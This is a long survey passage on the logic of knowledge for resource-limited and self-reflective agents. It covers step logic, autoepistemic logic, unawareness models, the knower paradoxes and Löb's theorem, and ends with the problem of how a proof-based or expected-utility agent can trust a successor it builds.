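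Defenders of the approach can reply that a modeller needs a suitable unit only for the agent being modelled. An engineer can measure how long a particular program takes to apply modus ponens and use that as μ. Rasmussen leaves open the rules and the resources each one takes for this reason. As with Pucella's deductive systems, the reply works better for programs than for people, and Rasmussen does not assume that people reason by applying such rules.

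### Short proofs that are hard to find

Measures based on the length of a proof also leave out the work of finding it. The equation 2 × 4026 = 8052 proves that 8052 is not prime, and 83 × 97 = 8051 proves the same for 8051. The proofs are equally long, but 8052 is obviously even, while a factor of 8051 takes much longer to find.

Rasmussen's operator counts only the steps that lead to the conclusion. It therefore gives the number of steps for an agent that happens to make the right inferences, and omits failed attempts. Justification terms omit them too. In step logic, the agent avoids failed attempts by making every possible inference at once, so the search produces extra conclusions but takes no extra time. Limited belief accounts for failed attempts better, because its levels describe what a definite procedure finds after trying all the splits. The bound of (2n)^k covers unsuccessful splits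 as well as successful ones.

Rasmussen also assigns modus ponens the same cost on every occasion. This may be accurate for an agent that has just heard both premises, but it leaves out the effort of retrieving a stored premise, which Stalnaker emphasised.

### Closure in the limit

Most of these models keep some form of closure. Given a complete set of rules, Rasmussen's and Duc's agents can eventually derive every consequence of what they know. Duc's agent counts as able to know a conclusion "after some reasoning" even if the proof would take longer than the age of the universe, which is little different from saying that it knows the conclusion implicitly. Costs and levels are more informative because they allow a deadline. An analyst can ask whether an eavesdropper could recover a key below a certain cost, rather than whether she could do so with unlimited time.

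Even reaching closure in the limit requires strong assumptions. Rasmussen adopts an axiom that the agent still knows everything it knew before, however much further reasoning it does. He points out that this requires a perfect memory and a world that does not change while the agent thinks, and he concedes that both are implausible in many situations. An agent with limited memory may discard an intermediate result that it needs later. In a changing world, a premise may become false while the agent is still using it. For example, if a planner starts from "the train is two minutes away" and reasons for a minute, its plan will be out of date because the train is now only one minute away.

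Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis avoid these assumptions by denying that a real-world agent has a final set of conclusions. The agent receives new observations, changes its belief about the time at every tick, and may abandon earlier conclusions. This describes a working robot more accurately but loses general guarantees. If the observer knows the agent's rules and every observation it will have made by tick 50, she can still calculate what it believes then. But she can no longer assume that a sentence it has correctly derived will still be among its beliefs when it has to act.

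## What a limited reasoner can know about its own ignorance

An agent that wants to call Smith has to notice that it does not know his number before it can plan to look it up. Moore (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, uses a telephone call to show that a planner must reason about information it lacks. In the logic S5, the agent notices at once because negative introspection holds automatically. An agent with limited deduction has to work out that it does not know something, which can be harder than working out what it does know.

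### Inferring a fact from not knowing it

Moore believes that he has no elder brother. He reasons that if he had one he would know about it, and he knows of none. Nobody told him that he has none, and he did not work it out from other evidence. He calls such reasoning autoepistemic and distinguishes it from guessing by what is usual. Someone might guess that Moore is an eldest son because most graduates of his university are, but that guess could be wrong even if the statistic is right. The autoepistemic inference is valid, so its conclusion is true if its premises are. New information can still overturn it. If his parents told him about an elder brother, the premise that he knows of none would no longer be true.

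Moore's autoepistemic logic describes an agent that reasons this way about its own beliefs. Following Stalnaker, he requires the total set of beliefs T of an ideally rational agent to meet three conditions:

- T contains every propositional consequence of its members.
- If φ is in T, so is Bφ ("I believe φ").
- If φ is not in T, then ¬Bφ is in T.

The agent therefore has deductive closure and perfect introspection about its beliefs. These conditions allow it to believe things for no reason, so Moore also ties its beliefs to a set of premises A:

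T is a stable expansion of A if and only if T is the set of propositional consequences of A ∪ {Bφ : φ ∈ T} ∪ {¬Bφ : φ ∉ T}.

T appears on both sides of this definition, so the agent cannot build T up one inference at a time, but it can guess and check. For each claim Bφ that occurs in the premises, the agent supposes that it believes φ or that it does not. The guess succeeds if, of these φ, the ones it supposed it believes are exactly the ones that follow from the premises and suppositions. In the table, b stands for "I have an elder brother".

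| Premises | Guesses that succeed | Stable expansions |
|---|---|---|
| b → Bb | not believing b | one, containing ¬b |
| b → Bb, and b | believing b | one, containing b |
| ¬Bp → p | none | none |
| Bp → p | believing p; not believing p | two |
| ¬Bp → q, and ¬Bq → p | believing only p; believing only q | two |

The premise ¬Bp → p means "if I do not believe p, then p". If the agent does not believe p, then p follows from the premise, so the agent should believe it. If the agent does believe p, the premise is true whether or not p is true, so it gives the agent no reason to believe p. An ideally rational agent therefore has no acceptable set of beliefs based on this premise alone. An agent in Moore's logic has this problem only if someone gives it such a premise. Under the predicate approach, an agent can form similar sentences about itself, and perfect introspection becomes inconsistent.

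The premise Bp → p causes the opposite problem. If the agent believes p, the premise justifies that belief even when nothing else does. Moore shows that an ideally rational agent believes every sentence of this form, but only as a consequence of its other beliefs. An agent that assumes from the start that it is infallible can justify believing anything. In *Ideal Introspective Belief*, Konolige separates an agent's assumptions about its final beliefs from the principles that link a sentence to the claim that the agent can prove it. He then asks how few such assumptions an ideal agent can make, and how weak or strong its principles can be.

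Guessing and checking takes a lot of computation. If the premises contain n different claims about belief, there are 2ⁿ guesses, and checking even one requires working out what follows from it in propositional logic. Deciding whether a finite set of propositional premises has a stable expansion is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Even an agent that always guessed correctly would have to confirm its guess, which can take exponential time with the best known methods.

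Moore concedes that no finite agent reasons this way, but expects rational agents to approach his model as their time and memory increase. An agent that is still reasoning cannot safely imitate that model. Suppose the step-logic agent in the chain example also starts with the premise "whenever I do not know r, r is false". At tick 2 it concludes that it did not know r at tick 1. At tick 3 it infers from this that r is false, but it also infers r from q and "q implies r". The premise would be true of an agent that had finished reasoning, but it is false of this one. To infer that it has no elder brother, a limited agent needs a reason to think that if it had one, it would have concluded so by now.

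### Ignorance that no program can establish

Some agents can never have such a reason for every question. Suppose an agent is a program that knows whatever it can derive from a standard set of axioms for arithmetic and lists its conclusions one by one. It can achieve positive introspection because after listing φ it can list Kφ, then KKφ, and so on. It never finishes this series, but every member eventually appears.

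Full negative introspection would require the program to list ¬Kφ for every arithmetical sentence φ that it cannot derive. If it did this without error, anyone could find out whether φ was derivable by running the program and waiting. φ would eventually appear if it was derivable, and ¬Kφ would appear if it was not. This would decide which sentences follow from the axioms, but the work of Church and Turing implies that no program can do so. Full and accurate negative introspection is therefore uncomputable for such an agent, however fast its hardware, even if φ is always a plain statement about numbers.

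The obstacle does not arise in propositional logic, where checking every combination of truth values always settles whether a sentence follows from the premises.

The difficulty also depends on what the agent claims about its ignorance:

| Claim | How a program can establish it |
|---|---|
| I can derive φ | derive φ |
| I had not derived φ by tick 50 | search the record of tick 50 |
| I will never derive φ | no method works for every φ |

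In step logic, an agent's claims about its own ignorance refer to a particular time step. *A Preliminary Excursion into Step logics* points out that the agent has only finitely many beliefs at each step, which makes possible a "genuinely computational solution to introspection". Claims about a single step are weaker than undated ones, because an agent that did not know r at step 1 may still be about to infer it.

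### Answering questions about oneself

Konolige (1985), in *A Computational Theory of Belief Introspection*, wanted a theory that would describe introspection and give designers an effective way to add it to robots. In his account, an agent finds out whether it believes r by querying its own belief system about r. If the answer is yes, it concludes that it believes r, and if the answer is no, it concludes that it does not.

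Suppose a robot in the chain example can apply modus ponens only once. It queries r, fails to derive it, and concludes that it does not believe r. This conclusion is correct in the deduction model because the robot believes only what its own rules can derive. The robot runs those rules, so it does not need a theory of them. To find out whether it believes that it believes q, it makes one query inside another. A robot with weak rules can therefore introspect accurately, even though it is far from logically omniscient.

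A robot that queries its own beliefs can conclude that it does not believe something only if the query ends. The finite computations in Kaplan and Schubert's model always end, but a theorem prover for arithmetic may run forever. If the robot stops its prover after a minute, it can correctly report that it found no proof in that time. Asking the robot whether it believes r can also make it start to believe r, if belief means storage in memory and the robot stores whatever it derives.

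A designer may care more about preventing false beliefs about the robot's own state than about covering every case. David Israel, who worked with Moore, proposed an axiom for this purpose:

Bφ → ¬B¬Bφ

An agent may hold many beliefs without having an opinion about whether it holds them, but if it believes φ, it does not also believe that it does not believe φ. Israel also rejected the principle that agents believe Bφ → φ, on the ground that it is irrational to think oneself in no way mistaken.

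Limited agents can satisfy his axiom if they keep their records up to date. In the chain example, an agent that stored an undated "I do not know r" at tick 2 and kept it would violate the axiom at tick 3, when it infers r. A step-logic agent avoids this because its dated record, "I did not know r at tick 1", remains true.

### Knowledge from inexact observation

Timothy Williamson's argument against positive introspection concerns knowledge of the outside world, where an agent cannot settle the matter by searching its memory. Suppose a woman looks at a distant tree that is 500 inches tall. She cannot judge its height to the nearest inch, but she can see that it is not 400 inches tall. Her eyesight leaves a margin for error: if the tree were i + 1 inches tall, she would not know that it was not i inches tall. The following therefore holds for every whole number i:

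If she knows that the tree is not i inches tall, then it is not i + 1 inches tall.

Suppose she has thought about her eyesight and knows all these conditionals. The argument then runs as follows:

1. She knows that the tree is not 400 inches tall.
2. By positive introspection, she knows that she knows this.
3. She also knows the conditional for i = 400. By deductive closure, she knows that the tree is not 401 inches tall.

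Repeating the last two steps with 401 shows that she knows the tree is not 402 inches tall, and after 100 rounds she knows that it is not 500 inches tall. But the tree is 500 inches tall, and factivity rules out knowing a falsehood.

Williamson gives up positive introspection, and a small possible-worlds model shows that the other assumptions are consistent without it. From any world, let the accessible worlds be those where the tree's height differs by at most 10 inches. If the tree is 500 inches tall, she knows that it is at least 490 inches tall. She does not know that she knows this, because for all she knows the tree is 490 inches tall, and if it were, she could not rule out its being only 480. Deductive closure, factivity and all the conditionals hold in this model.

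Negative introspection also fails. When the tree is 500 inches tall, she does not know that it is not 510. For all she knows, it is 490, and if it were, she would know that it is not 510. So she does not know that she lacks this knowledge.

One could keep positive introspection and give up deductive closure, which the argument uses in step 3. If the woman stops after 30 rounds, she has concluded only that the tree is not 430 inches tall, which is true. But limited deductive power only delays the contradiction, because each round is easy and a patient person could complete all 100. If every inference she completed gave her knowledge, she would still end up knowing a falsehood. Someone who blames closure must therefore hold that she can correctly infer a conclusion from things she knows and still not know it, perhaps because small risks of error add up. One could also deny that she knows all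 the conditionals, but knowing them takes only modest knowledge of her own eyesight.

The argument does not affect a program's beliefs about its own memory, because the program can check exactly whether it has stored "the tree is at least 490 inches tall". Whether that stored sentence is knowledge also depends on the tree and the camera.

### Possibilities the agent has never considered

Negative introspection fails most clearly when a question has never occurred to the agent. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) describes someone who has a house built without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wants. He does not know that they forbid it, and he does not know that he lacks this knowledge.

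Economists had tried to represent such cases with possible worlds, which they call states, by choosing an accessibility relation that violates negative introspection. In one example, a dog barks if a man breaks in, and a cat howls if a dog breaks in. One night both are silent. Sherlock Holmes infers that there was no intruder, but Watson infers nothing and still considers all three states possible (a man broke in, a dog broke in, or neither did). Watson does not know that there is a human intruder. He also does not know that he does not know this, because he considers it possible that he is in the state where the dog barks and he does know.

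Dekel and colleagues find a flaw in this apparent example of unawareness. Watson is unaware of a human intruder only in the state without an intruder, so in this model "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is the same event as "there is no intruder". He always knows that he does not know this event, so he counts as aware of it. He is then aware of being unaware of a human intruder, which is absurd.

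To show that the problem is general, they require three things of an agent that is unaware of φ:

- Plausibility: it does not know φ, and it does not know that it does not know φ.
- KU introspection: it does not know that it is unaware of φ.
- AU introspection: it is unaware of being unaware of φ.

They prove that if these conditions hold at every state, an agent that knows whatever is true at every state is never unaware of anything. Suppose the agent is unaware of φ. By AU introspection, it is unaware of being unaware of φ. By plausibility, it then does not know that it does not know that it is unaware of φ. But by KU introspection, it is true at every state that the agent does not know it is unaware of φ. So the agent fails to know something that is true at every state, which contradicts the assumption.

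Dropping the assumption that the agent knows such truths does not help if the agent still knows everything that follows from any single thing it knows. A sentence true at every state follows from any sentence, so an agent that knows anything also knows that sentence. A weaker assumption is that an agent aware of φ knows obvious truths such as "φ implies φ". Even then, an agent that is unaware of even one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

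Dekel and colleagues trace the result to two features of standard models. First, every sentence is either true or false at each state. Second, sentences true at the same states can replace each other in claims about knowledge and awareness, which extends closure under logical equivalence to awareness. A model with the second feature cannot distinguish "I do not know that I am unaware of φ" from "p or not p" if both are true at every state.

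### Ways around the theorem

Dekel and colleagues suggest giving up the first feature. If an agent has never thought of φ, then φ could be neither true nor false in a state as the agent perceives it. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, develop a generalised model for several agents, with separate state spaces for richer and poorer vocabularies. *Unawareness of Theorems* also uses several state spaces, to study otherwise rational people who make numerical mistakes because they are unaware of a theorem.

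Awareness sets give up the second feature, because an agent can be aware of one sentence and not of an equivalent one. Negative introspection then survives in a restricted form:

If an agent is aware of φ and does not know φ, it knows that it does not know φ.

Suppose Zoe does not know whether there is a dog in her yard. The restricted principle requires her to know that she does not know this if she has the concept of a dog, but not if she has never heard of dogs. The principle holds for explicit knowledge in an awareness model with the accessibility relation of S5, if awareness of a sentence depends only on its atoms and the agent has the same awareness set at every accessible world. Kubono and Tojo adopt that last condition because it ensures that agents implicitly know what they are aware of.

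The restriction handles cases where the agent lacks a concept, but not cases where it hasn't finished searching for a proof. If knowledge means derivability, there is still no algorithm that satisfies the restricted principle for an agent that is aware of every sentence of arithmetic.

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, keep the standard state space but challenge the theorem's scope. They argue that the conditions on unawareness need to hold only at states representing situations the modeller wants to describe, not at states included only to represent what the agent cannot rule out. The conditions themselves support this restriction, because they imply that an agent unaware of φ does not know that it does not know that it is unaware of φ. To represent this, a model normally needs a state where the agent does know that it is unaware of φ, and KU introspection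 fails at that state. Fritz and Lederman construct a model in which the agent is unaware of something at the state of interest and all three conditions hold there.

They also prove a new impossibility result that needs its assumptions only at that state. Suppose that an agent aware of "not φ" is aware of φ, and that an agent aware of a conjunction is aware of both parts. In a standard model, an agent aware of a sentence is also aware of every sentence true at the same states. An agent aware of φ is therefore aware of "φ and (p or not p)", and so of "p or not p" and its negation, "not (p or not p)". That negation is true at no state, and neither is its conjunction with any sentence ψ, so the agent is aware of the conjunction and therefore of ψ. Fritz and Lederman reply that "aware" can mean attending to something, having the concepts for it or being able to process it, and that for two of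 these notions an agent can be aware of a conjunction without being aware of its parts. Standard models may therefore work for some kinds of unawareness but not for a missing concept.

*On the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2023) instead weakens the assumption that an agent knows anything that is true in every state. If the three conditions hold in every state, this cannot be the only change, because an agent that still knew everything that follows from what it knows would know nothing in any state where it was unaware of something.

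In a later paper, *Knowing that you do not know everything*, Rathke (2026) keeps factivity and that form of closure but lets the agent fail to know Ω, the event that is true at every state. Rathke proves that the agent can never know that it fails to know Ω. If it knew this at some state, factivity would imply that it does not know Ω there, but closure would imply that it does, because every event implies Ω. Through learning, the agent may discover that it failed to know Ω earlier, but it still cannot know that it fails to know Ω now.

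An agent that knows anything also knows Ω, so an agent that does not know Ω knows nothing. The theorem therefore shows that no agent can know that it knows nothing. Rathke's conclusion that a rational agent cannot know whether it knows everything is too strong. Zoe, for example, knows that she does not know whether there is a dog, so she can know that she does not know everything.

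## Contradictions in agents that reason about their own knowledge

When Zoe concludes that she does not know everything, she makes the general statement that there is at least one truth she does not know. Bolander's predicate can express this, but Hintikka's operator K cannot. An agent that can make such statements can also contradict itself using only principles that seem harmless.

### General statements about one's own beliefs

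Under the predicate approach, an agent expresses "some of my beliefs are false" as

∃x (Bx ∧ ¬True(x)),

where x stands for the name of a sentence. In Hintikka's language "Bx" is ungrammatical, because an operator needs a formula after it and x is not one. An agent limited to operators would have to go through its beliefs one by one: "I believe p but p is false, or I believe q but q is false", and so on. The list would be out of date as soon as it formed a new belief.

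In one of Bolander's examples, a program called Ole sends two other programs, Bill and Sue, to search the internet for information about cool jazz. From their reports, Ole works out that Bill has visited every site that Sue has. It infers that Bill knows everything about cool jazz that Sue knows, so it questions only Bill and gives Sue a new task. Ole has not read what they found, so it could not list the individual facts instead of using this general statement.

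The predicate can also replace several special operators. A group has common knowledge of φ if everyone in it knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on without end. In the muddy-children puzzle, the father's announcement makes it common knowledge that at least one child is muddy. Operator logics usually add a new operator for common knowledge, with its own axioms. Bolander expresses it in one sentence that generalises over every statement of the form "a knows that b knows that … φ".

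A defender of operators could add one for "knows at least as much as", or could let variables range over propositions, as in ∃p (Bp ∧ ¬p). Bolander objects that adding operators would force designers to extend the logic whenever an agent needed a new notion. He mentions higher-order logics as an alternative but does not investigate them. He also concedes that his own choice, predicate logic, has a disadvantage, because no program can determine for every formula whether it is a theorem, as a program can for propositional epistemic logic.

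To use the predicate, an agent needs a name for every sentence. Bolander gives each symbol a number and combines them. The opening bracket is 3 and the closing bracket is 5, so the string "()" is named by 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. Statements about sentences then become statements about numbers. The agent also needs some arithmetic, and Robinson's Q, a short list of axioms about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication, is enough. Q is weak, but it can represent every computable operation on numbers, and therefore every mechanical operation on sentences.

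### Adding closure back

The predicate approach does not by itself make an agent logically omniscient, because the modeller chooses which names K is true of, much as if she were listing stored sentences.

However, an agent described this way cannot reason with what it knows. The robot in the blocks world has modus ponens, but that rule applies to whole sentences, and the two facts the robot has stored about the blocks are inside K. So it cannot derive that it knows the black block is not on the dotted block. To make the inference possible, Bolander adds reflection principles, axiom schemes that state general properties of the agent's knowledge, such as deductive closure and knowledge of logical truths. The contradictions arise from principles of this kind.

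### How a sentence can be about itself

The diagonal lemma provides the sentence that leads to the contradiction. The lemma concerns formulas with a blank, such as "x has fewer than 100 letters". Diagonalising a formula means filling its blank with the formula's own name. The example becomes "'x has fewer than 100 letters' has fewer than 100 letters", which is true. Diagonalisation is mechanical, so Q can represent it.

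Now let α be the formula "the agent does not know the diagonalisation of x", and let β be the result of diagonalising α:

β: The agent does not know the diagonalisation of α.

The diagonalisation of α is β itself. So β is true if and only if the agent does not know β, and Q proves this equivalence:

β ↔ ¬Kβ

This makes β a knower sentence. The same construction works for any property that the agent's language can express, not only for being unknown.

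Forbidding phrases like "this sentence" would not rule out β, which contains no such phrase. Bolander (2005) explains in *Self-reference and Logic* why self-reference is hard to keep out. If an agent can refer to all its own sentences and can make a statement about everything it can refer to, that statement is also about itself.

### Montague's theorem

David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the knower paradox in 1960. It concerns a sentence β that is true exactly when the agent does not know β. If the agent knows β, then β is true, because knowledge is factive, and so the agent does not know β. This is a contradiction, so the agent does not know β. It follows that β is true, and we have proved β.

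So far, β is only a truth that this agent cannot know. Someone else can know it, because it concerns only this agent's knowledge. The paradox arises when the agent follows the same proof and comes to know β after all.

Montague turned this reasoning into a theorem in 1963. In Bolander's version, factivity and deductive closure are inconsistent with Q when the agent also has two further principles:

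- Self-trust, which means that the agent knows its knowledge is factive: K(Kφ → φ).
- Knowledge of arithmetic: Kφ, for every theorem φ of Q.

The derivation takes ten lines:

| Line | Sentence | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | β → ¬Kβ | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | Kβ → β | factivity |
| 3 | ¬Kβ | logic, from 1 and 2 |
| 4 | K(β → ¬Kβ) | knowledge of arithmetic |
| 5 | K(Kβ → β) | self-trust |
| 6 | K((Kβ → β) → ((β → ¬Kβ) → ¬Kβ)) | knowledge of arithmetic, which includes logical truths |
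| 7 | K((β → ¬Kβ) → ¬Kβ) | closure, from 5 and 6 |
| 8 | K¬Kβ | closure, from 4 and 7 |
| 9 | K(¬Kβ → β) | knowledge of arithmetic |
| 10 | Kβ | closure, from 8 and 9 |

Line 10 contradicts line 3. As Bolander points out, the proof uses the same reasoning twice. Lines 1 to 3 prove that the agent does not know β, and lines 4 to 8 repeat that proof inside the agent's knowledge. Montague's own proof is longer and uses a more complicated sentence because he assumed only that the agent knows the axioms of logic and arithmetic, not all their theorems.

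The proof uses closure only three times, so reasoning slowly gives an agent little protection from the contradiction. An agent that reasons one step at a time, as in step logic, would reach it within a few steps if it had these principles and happened to consider β.

### Inconsistent principles for belief

Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that the problem remains if we give up factivity and describe the agent's beliefs instead. Lines 4 to 10 do not use factivity, so an agent with the other three principles still believes β and believes that it does not believe β. By positive introspection, it also believes that it does believe β. It then believes both a sentence and its negation, which the consistency principle forbids.

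Thomason's agent still has self-trust, which David Israel had already rejected as irrational. Bolander's own theorem does without it. It concerns an agent with perfect introspection, which need not have true beliefs or think that its beliefs are true. The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent believes β. It also believes "β implies that I do not believe β", which is a theorem of arithmetic. By closure, it believes that it does not believe β.
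2. By positive introspection, it also believes that it believes β. Its beliefs are now inconsistent, so the supposition is false and the agent does not believe β.
3. By negative introspection, it believes that it does not believe β.
4. It believes "if I do not believe β, then β", another theorem of arithmetic. By closure, it believes β, which contradicts step 2.

The sentence in step 4 has the same form as ¬Bp → p, the premise that left Moore's ideal agent with no acceptable set of beliefs. Bolander's agent, however, gets the step 4 sentence from arithmetic.

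The table shows which principles each theorem uses. For belief, read B in place of K.

| Principle | Formula | Montague, knowledge (1963) | Thomason, belief (1980) | Bolander, perfect introspection (2003) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of arithmetic | Kφ, for theorems φ of Q | yes | yes | yes |
| Deductive closure | K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) | yes | yes | yes |
| Factivity | Kφ → φ | yes | no | no |
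| Self-trust | K(Kφ → φ) | yes | yes | no |
| Consistency | ¬(Kφ ∧ K¬φ) | no | yes | yes |
| Positive introspection | Kφ → KKφ | no | yes | yes |
| Negative introspection | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | no | no | yes |

Deductive closure and knowledge of arithmetic are the only assumptions that appear in all three columns. No principle about truth or introspection is involved in every contradiction, so a theorist who wants to preserve an agent's self-knowledge has a reason to weaken its deduction instead.

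### A robot that knows nothing about a block

Bolander gives an example in which a paradox arises without anyone intending to construct one. This answers the possible objection that an agent has no reason to think about β, a sentence that logicians constructed to cause problems.

Someone adds a striped block to the blocks world and asks the robot to put it on the dotted one. The robot has no information about the striped block, so it should ask where the block is. To do that, it first has to notice its own ignorance, which it records like this:

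φ: I know no sentence about the striped block.

The robot needs a definition of "about", and its designer chooses a natural one: a sentence is about a block if it contains that block's name. The robot can check this mechanically. Suppose that it knows φ:

1. By factivity, φ is true, so the robot knows no sentence that contains the striped block's name.
2. φ contains the striped block's name.
3. So the robot does not know φ, which contradicts the supposition.

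This argument requires only that the robot apply ordinary logic to a sentence it knows, with factivity as the one reflection principle. It needs neither the diagonal lemma nor the closure principle. Rathke proved that no agent can know that it knows nothing, and the robot fails in a similar way on a single subject. Bolander draws a comparison with the remark "I know only two things about Malaysia", which seems to be a third thing the speaker knows about Malaysia.

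The designer can avoid this contradiction by defining "about" more carefully, as Bolander later does. But the example shows that ordinary definitions can lead to contradictions too, not just artificial sentences. The designer only wanted to let the robot ask a sensible question, and she would have had to inspect the definition closely to see the problem.

An operator-based robot can record that, for every object, it does not know whether the object is on the striped block or the striped block is on the object. This statement causes no contradiction, but it covers only the block's position. The robot would need further statements for the block's weight, its owner and everything else the robot might not know.

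### Whether operators are any safer

Many researchers took Montague's theorem as a reason to treat "knows" as an operator. The seven principles are consistent when K is an operator and logical truths take the place of theorems of arithmetic, because all seven then hold in Zoe's model.

Zoe's model avoids the paradox because it cannot contain a knower sentence, which would be true at exactly the worlds where she does not know it. Suppose β were such a sentence. Zoe cannot distinguish w1 from w2. If β is true at both worlds, she knows it at both, so it must be false at both, which is a contradiction. If β is false at either world, she does not know it at either, so it must be true at both, which is also a contradiction.

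Perlis (1986), in *Self-Reference, Knowledge, Belief, and Modality*, argues that operators are no safer from contradiction than predicates once their language allows self-reference. *Languages with Self Reference II* likewise argues that the apparent advantages of operators then disappear. On this view, an operator logic is consistent because it leaves out the statements that made the predicate attractive.

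Even an operator-based agent can meet such a sentence if someone supplies it as a premise. The logician Raymond Smullyan set many of his puzzles on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose a native tells a visitor, "You will never believe that I am a knight." If the visitor trusts the rules of the island, he believes that the statement "the native is a knight" is true if and only if he never believes it. This is a knower sentence for belief, so a visitor with consistent beliefs, closure and perfect introspection runs into Bolander's contradiction. He can avoid the contradiction by doubting the rules of the island, but an agent whose knower sentence comes from arithmetic does not have that option.

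Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that S5 and KD45 cannot describe human-like agents. He says that people can reason about self-referential sentences, so a logic for such agents has to include these sentences, and S5 and KD45 become inconsistent when they do. He adds that logicians already accept self-reference when they define common knowledge of φ as "φ, and everyone knows this sentence".

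The argument from common knowledge is weak. Every possible-worlds model has an assignment of truth values that satisfies the definition of common knowledge, whereas no assignment satisfies the knower sentence in Zoe's model. Ahrenbach's main argument is stronger, but it depends on which agents a modeller wants to describe. S5 remains consistent for Halpern and Moses's processors, which form no sentences about their own knowledge.

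### Löb's theorem

An agent that cannot trust all its beliefs might still be able to trust some of them. Martin Löb proved a theorem in the 1950s that determines which ones. He was studying proof in arithmetic, but Smullyan pointed out in *Logicians who reason about themselves* (1986) that results about systems that prove sentences also hold for reasoners who believe them.

Suppose the visitor to the island wants to know whether a cure works. He thinks that confidence helps patients recover, so he believes "if I believe that the cure will work, then it will". A native tells him, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, then the cure will work." The visitor reasons:

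"Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I will believe what he told me. I will also be aware of believing that he is a knight, so I will conclude that the cure will work. And if I believe that, it will. So if I ever believe that he is a knight, the cure will work. But that is just what he said, so he is a knight. Now I believe that he is a knight, so the cure will work."

The visitor has convinced himself without any medical evidence. The general proof follows the same course. Let φ be any sentence. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence ψ that plays the part of "he is a knight". The agent must have closure and positive introspection and know that it has them. It must also know its own theorems, which means that whenever it derives a sentence, it can derive that it believes that sentence. Each line in the table is a conclusion that the agent can draw:

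| Line | Sentence | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (Bψ → φ) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | Bψ → B(Bψ → φ) | knowledge of its own theorems, applied to 1, and closure |
| 3 | Bψ → BBψ | positive introspection |
| 4 | Bψ → Bφ | closure, from 2 and 3 |
| 5 | Bφ → φ | assumption: the agent trusts its belief in φ |
| 6 | Bψ → φ | logic, from 4 and 5 |
| 7 | ψ | logic, from 1 and 6 |
| 8 | Bψ | knowledge of its own theorems, applied to 7 |
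| 9 | φ | logic, from 6 and 8 |

If the agent can derive "if I believe φ, then φ", it can also derive φ. So it can trust its belief in φ only if it already believes φ or is about to. Smullyan calls such a reasoner modest.

When φ is a contradiction, "if I believe φ, then φ" amounts to "I do not believe this contradiction". An agent that meets Löb's conditions and believes itself to be consistent will therefore derive a contradiction. This is a version of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which implies that a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The agent may still be consistent if it does not believe that it is.

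By Löb's theorem, an agent with these powers that trusts all its beliefs ends up believing every sentence. This is a stronger reason to reject self-trust than Israel's. Ahrenbach notes that giving up the factivity of knowledge would let perfect introspection coexist with self-reference, but he does not defend this because it would allow people to know falsehoods.

### Approving a successor

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a practical form of the problem. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving it safe. The agent considers building a successor with the same rule and axioms but faster hardware. The successor seems at least as trustworthy as its builder.

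The builder cannot check the successor's actions in advance, because the point of a faster successor is that it will find plans its builder has not thought of. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, cite this requirement under the name of the Vingean principle: trust has to come from general reasoning about the successor, without predicting what it will do. The natural argument is:

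1. The successor will perform an action only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. If it has proved that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
3. So every action that the successor performs will be safe.

The builder uses the same axioms as the successor, so step 2 requires it to trust its own proofs. By Löb's theorem, it can establish step 2 for a particular action only if it can prove that the action is safe. If it could establish step 2 for every action, it could prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones.

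The builder can approve a successor with weaker axioms, because a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one makes no mistakes. But that successor would have to weaken the axioms again to approve its own successor. If each generation gives up one of ten added axioms, the eleventh has none left to give up. A person would find this caution absurd in an agent that has no reason to doubt its axioms.

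Some agents that rely on proof can avoid the difficulty in certain environments. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, reports an earlier result that certain agents can approve successors similar to themselves if they can prove some basic facts about their environment. He shows that agents can prove these facts in environments with a particular causal structure.

Another response is to stop requiring proof. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They therefore study agents that maximize expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Their agents use updateless decision theory, which evaluates each choice as if the agent were committing to it before learning its situation.

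They first consider an agent that chooses its entire plan in one step, including its response to every possible observation. They prove that if a plan's value depends only on the resulting behaviour, the agent never strictly prefers a plan in which it modifies itself. They find this unsatisfying because such an agent makes only one decision, so it has no later decisions to trust.

An agent that chooses one response at a time has later decisions to trust, but it may coordinate badly with itself. In their example, an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and it forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it does better to press red now, even though green both times would earn more. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent of this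 kind never strictly prefers to modify itself if it faces no such traps. They admit that this assumption is too close to the conclusion. The theorem assumes that the agent regards its own decisions as good, which is why it trusts its later ones. They then look for assumptions under which the agent would have to reason its way to that trust.

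## Restricting which sentences introspection covers

Montague, Thomason and Bolander all derived their contradictions by applying the reflection principles to a knower sentence. A theorist who wants to keep both classical logic and the principles can therefore try to restrict which sentences the principles cover. Closure, factivity and introspection would then hold for sentences about blocks, telephone numbers and other agents, but not for a knower sentence. Bolander argues that an agent loses nothing by this, because reasoning about such sentences yields no useful conclusions. The actual loss depends on how many harmless sentences the restriction also excludes.

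### Operators as the strictest restriction

The operator approach allows the fewest sentences. An operator applies only to a complete sentence, so every claim about knowledge contains the sentence it is about as a proper part. No sentence is a proper part of itself, so no sentence can be about itself. Knowledge comes in levels, starting with plain facts, then knowledge of those facts, then knowledge of that knowledge.

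The levels prevent contradictions only while the rest of the language stays weak. Bolander notes that Nicholas Asher and Hans Kamp in 1986 and Patrick Grim in 1993 concluded, like Perlis, that operators too lead to contradictions once the language can encode its own sentences and substitute expressions into them.

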